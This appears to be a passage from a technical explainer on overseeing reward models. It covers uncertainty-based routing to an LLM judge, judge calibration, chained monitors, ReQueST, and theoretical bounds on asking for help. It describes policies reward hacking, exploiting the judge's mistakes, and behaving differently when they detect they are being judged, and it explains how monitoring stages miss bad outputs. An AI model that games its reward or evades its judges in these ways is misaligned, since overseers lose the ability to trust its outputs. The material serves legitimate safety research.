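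On the hardest pairs in RM-Bench, the preference model alone was right 44.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the judge alone was right 78.9% of the time. Routing 44.1% of the whole benchmark to the judge by uncertainty brought accuracy on the hard pairs to only 65.3%. The router must have missed many of the remaining errors because *u* was low on those pairs, so the preference model was misjudging style even in answers that resembled its training data.

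### Results in policy training

Xu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on 19,456 prompts. The first two benchmarks in the table measure how often a judge model preferred the trained policy's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for routing by uncertainty and the second for random routing.

| Source of the reward | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
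|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Preference model only | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| About 6.5% of pairs judged | 28.9% / 26.5% | 26.3% / 25.7% | 7.65 / 7.71 |
| About 9% judged | 28.9% / 27.7% | 26.3% / 25.1% | 7.63 / 7.41 |
| About 18% judged | 29.8% / 28.5% | 26.5% / 26.0% | 7.71 / 7.45 |

Routing by uncertainty did better in eight of the nine comparisons, but the differences are small. The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about 2 points either way, which is more than the gain over the preference model alone. When the judge was called on about 6.5% or 9% of pairs, random routing did worse on Arena-Hard than never calling the judge. It is hard to see why a better judge's verdicts would lower the score, so this may be noise, or the judge's fixed values of 2 and −2 may fit badly with the preference model's scale.

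The policy's own answers also looked more familiar than the benchmark pairs. A threshold of 1.30 sent 42.5% of RewardBench to the judge but only 9% of the pairs from policy training, so the judge had less to correct. The run lasted only 76 batches, which may be too short for serious reward hacking to develop. The experiment therefore doesn't test the router against a policy that has had time to find exploits.

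For longer runs, Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold to keep the number of calls within the judge's capacity (theirs accepted 200 a minute). This would prevent a backlog, but if the policy began producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, the threshold would rise just when more answers needed checking. A developer who does this should track the threshold and treat a rise as a warning sign.

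### The judge has to be right about the unfamiliar case

Deferral helps only if the judge is more reliable than the reward model on the cases it receives. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, the judge, DeepSeek-R1, was right 95.5% of the time and the preference model 95.8%. On RM-Bench's chat questions, the judge was wrong on 23% of pairs. A policy can also learn to exploit the judge's errors, because the judge's verdicts become part of the policy's reward.

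*Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses a cascade of judge models, calibrated on human-labelled examples so that the verdicts it accepts agree with people at a chosen rate. To test the cascade on unfamiliar answers, the paper calibrated it on answers from one group of language models and evaluated it on answers from another. Over 1,000 random splits, the cascade met its target more than 90% of the time at every level tested, though it declined to judge slightly more cases. None of those models had been trained against the cascade, and a policy trained that way might be harder to judge.

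A judge's stated confidence is a poor guide to when it needs help. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked AI agents to estimate whether they had completed a task. In the worst case, Gemini predicted a success rate of 77% when the true rate was 22%. Asking the agents to look for bugs in the work usually gave the best calibration, but they remained overconfident.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that a judge, which can be a reward model, must detect when a case needs further guidance, because a judge that is inexpensive to run will often be weaker than the policy it oversees. Its uncertainty should be well calibrated against the most reliable oversight available. This remains difficult, partly because a policy may behave differently if it can detect that it is being judged, and partly because people will also be unsure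 about some questions.

This is a stricter standard than the router meets. Suppose ordinary annotators prefer the padded induction proof 70% of the time and careful experts prefer it 10%. A preference model that predicts 0.7 is perfectly calibrated to its training labels, but Google DeepMind's standard requires it to predict 0.1 or pass the case on. The router would do neither, because padded proofs are common in the training data and *u* is therefore low.

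To limit the expense, Google DeepMind suggests a chain of judges. A cheap first stage, such as an anomaly detector, flags most bad cases along with many harmless ones, and each later stage is more precise. Suppose 1,000 of a million answers are bad. The detector flags 90% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones, 100,800 in total. A judge model then flags 90% of the bad answers it receives and 1% of the good ones. That leaves 1,809 answers for a person to review, of which 45% are bad. The person never sees the 190 bad answers that the two stages missed.

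A person also can't always respond in time. For deployed systems, Google DeepMind lists other responses to a flag, such as substituting an action from a more trusted model or sampling several actions from the same policy and using the least suspicious one. If every sample looks suspicious, that is a further reason to investigate.

### Retraining on the flagged cases

Leike and colleagues expected uncertainty estimates to help decide when the policy should defer and which behaviour people should label next. These uses can be combined, because each deferred case comes back with a label that can be added to the reward model's training data. Xu and colleagues proposed adding these labels as an extension of their router but did not test it.

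As the preference model trains on labels for flagged cases, similar cases gradually stop being flagged. In the toy calculation above, the unrelated pair starts with an uncertainty of 3.3. After 45 labelled pairs like it, *u* drops below 1.35, and such pairs no longer go to the judge. This saves calls if the labels are right, but the formula for *u* doesn't take their accuracy into account. If a new kind of exploit fools the judge 45 times, the preference model learns the judge's mistake and starts scoring such cases on its own. The developer should therefore have people check some of the judge's labels before using them for training.

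Labelling uncertain cases may also be no better than labelling random ones. Gleave and Irving found no benefit from labelling the pairs on which their ensemble members disagreed most. They also tried picking a random ensemble member each time and labelling whatever it scored highest, but this brought no significant improvement either. Their candidates were ordinary summaries, though, not answers from a policy exploiting the reward model.

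### ReQueST: searching for errors before deployment

A developer doesn't have to wait for a policy to find the reward model's mistakes. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, described a method called ReQueST that invents behaviour and asks a person about it before any policy is deployed. It first learns a model of how the environment works, then uses this model to construct four kinds of hypothetical behaviour:

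- behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which should expose reward hacking
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which should cover unsafe situations
- behaviour as different as possible from anything labelled so far

The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. ReQueST retrains the reward models on these labels and repeats the process.

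In one test of ReQueST, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap near the top right corner. It started at the bottom left during training, so it rarely went near the trap, but in the final test it started at the top right. The initial examples showed that moving up and right led to the goal, and the reward model wrongly predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. ReQueST's first high-reward suggestions were therefore in the top right corner. The error disappeared once the simulated user labelled them neutral.

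Reddy and colleagues measured the false positive rate, the share of neutral or unsafe states that a reward model classified as good. ReQueST's reward model eventually made such errors only rarely, while reward models trained only on behaviour from the training environment kept the mistaken extrapolation. ReQueST's model also recognised every unsafe state and its agent never entered the trap, whereas the other models recognised no unsafe states and their agents failed 75% of the time.

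The test suited ReQueST unusually well because the users were programs with access to the true reward, and ReQueST could query any point on the map, including places the agent could not easily reach. When the test conditions matched the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods and sometimes did worse. In a car racing game, it worked best when its hypothetical behaviour had to be physically possible, since people may find strange images hard to judge. A similar search over text would have the same difficulty if the highest-scoring answers were gibberish, although a person could tell that gibberish doesn't deserve a high score.

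### How many questions a cautious learner needs

Theorists have studied how often a system must ask for help if it is never allowed a serious mistake. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the scheme of that name described earlier, in which, with high probability, every answer the learner gives must be within a chosen error ε, and it can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. The scheme lets an adversary choose the inputs in response to what the learner does, which suits reward models because their inputs come from a policy that adapts to them.

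If the set of hypotheses is finite and the labels contain no noise, the maximum number of labels the learner requests is one less than the number of hypotheses. It requests a label only when two remaining hypotheses disagree, so every label rules out at least one.

With the three scoring rules from the ensemble example, the learner needs at most two questions. A label for the answer with three steps and no checks would be enough, because each rule gives it a different score. But the rules agree about the answer with 50 steps and 50 checks, so the learner would score it without requesting a label. If annotators dislike such long answers, that score would be wrong, because none of the three rules is correct. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes the assumption that one hypothesis is exactly right.

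If the score is a weighted sum of *d* features, again without noise, the learner has to ask at most *d* questions. Suppose an answer with features (1, 1, 1) scores 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) scores 1. An answer with (0, 1, 1) must then score 2, whatever the weights are, so the learner needn't ask about it. It does have to ask about (0, 0, 1), which isn't a linear combination of the first two.

Noise raises the limit for the weighted sum to roughly *d*³/ε⁴. With *d* = 4,096 features and an error of ε = 0.1, that is about 700 trillion questions, though far fewer may be enough in practice. Even a single probability, such as the share of people who prefer one joke to another, takes up to 185 labels to estimate within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

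Some simple rules are also very hard to learn without making mistakes. Suppose an answer is acceptable only if it meets every criterion in some unknown subset of 40. A learner that guesses "unacceptable" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes. Li, Littman and Walsh show that if the learner must ask instead of guessing, it can need on the order of 2^20 questions, or about a million.

### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

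In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that may make small mistakes but not irreparable ones. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. It should avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor, while the share of steps on which it asks shrinks to zero.

Without further assumptions, an agent cannot both ask its mentor rarely and reliably avoid catastrophe. The possible situations can be divided into many regions, each with a different safe action, so asking about one region provides no information about the others. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most regions and will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

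Plaut and colleagues therefore make two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor's behaviour comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The second, which they call local generalisation, is that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as good in a similar one, losing at most *L* times the distance between the two situations.

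Their agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm, which proposes an action. The agent then finds the nearest situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is more than a distance *r* away, the agent asks for help again. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. If the proposal is wrong, the loss is at most *Lr*, because the mentor chose the same action nearby.

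The number of these questions is limited because each of the two possible outcomes can happen only so many times. If the mentor disagrees with the proposed action, the learning algorithm has made a mistake, and the first assumption limits how many mistakes it can make. If the mentor agrees, the new situation is more than *r* from every earlier one with that action, and a space of limited size can hold only so many points that far apart. The agent also occasionally asks at random so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

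Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also earn high reward in an environment where some actions can never be undone. Over *T* steps, the number of questions grows roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions in one dimension, 530,000 in ten and 930,000 in a hundred. The agent does become self-sufficient in the end, but with thousands of features it would ask at almost every step for any realistic length of training. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from existing data would reduce the number considerably. A reward model already has such data in its training comparisons.

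The agent must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. In their example, two spots on an X-ray are 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, the agent must treat the spots as far apart, however alike they look. A reward model would likewise have to treat a valid proof and a copy with one false step as far apart, and training on comparisons does not guarantee that it will.
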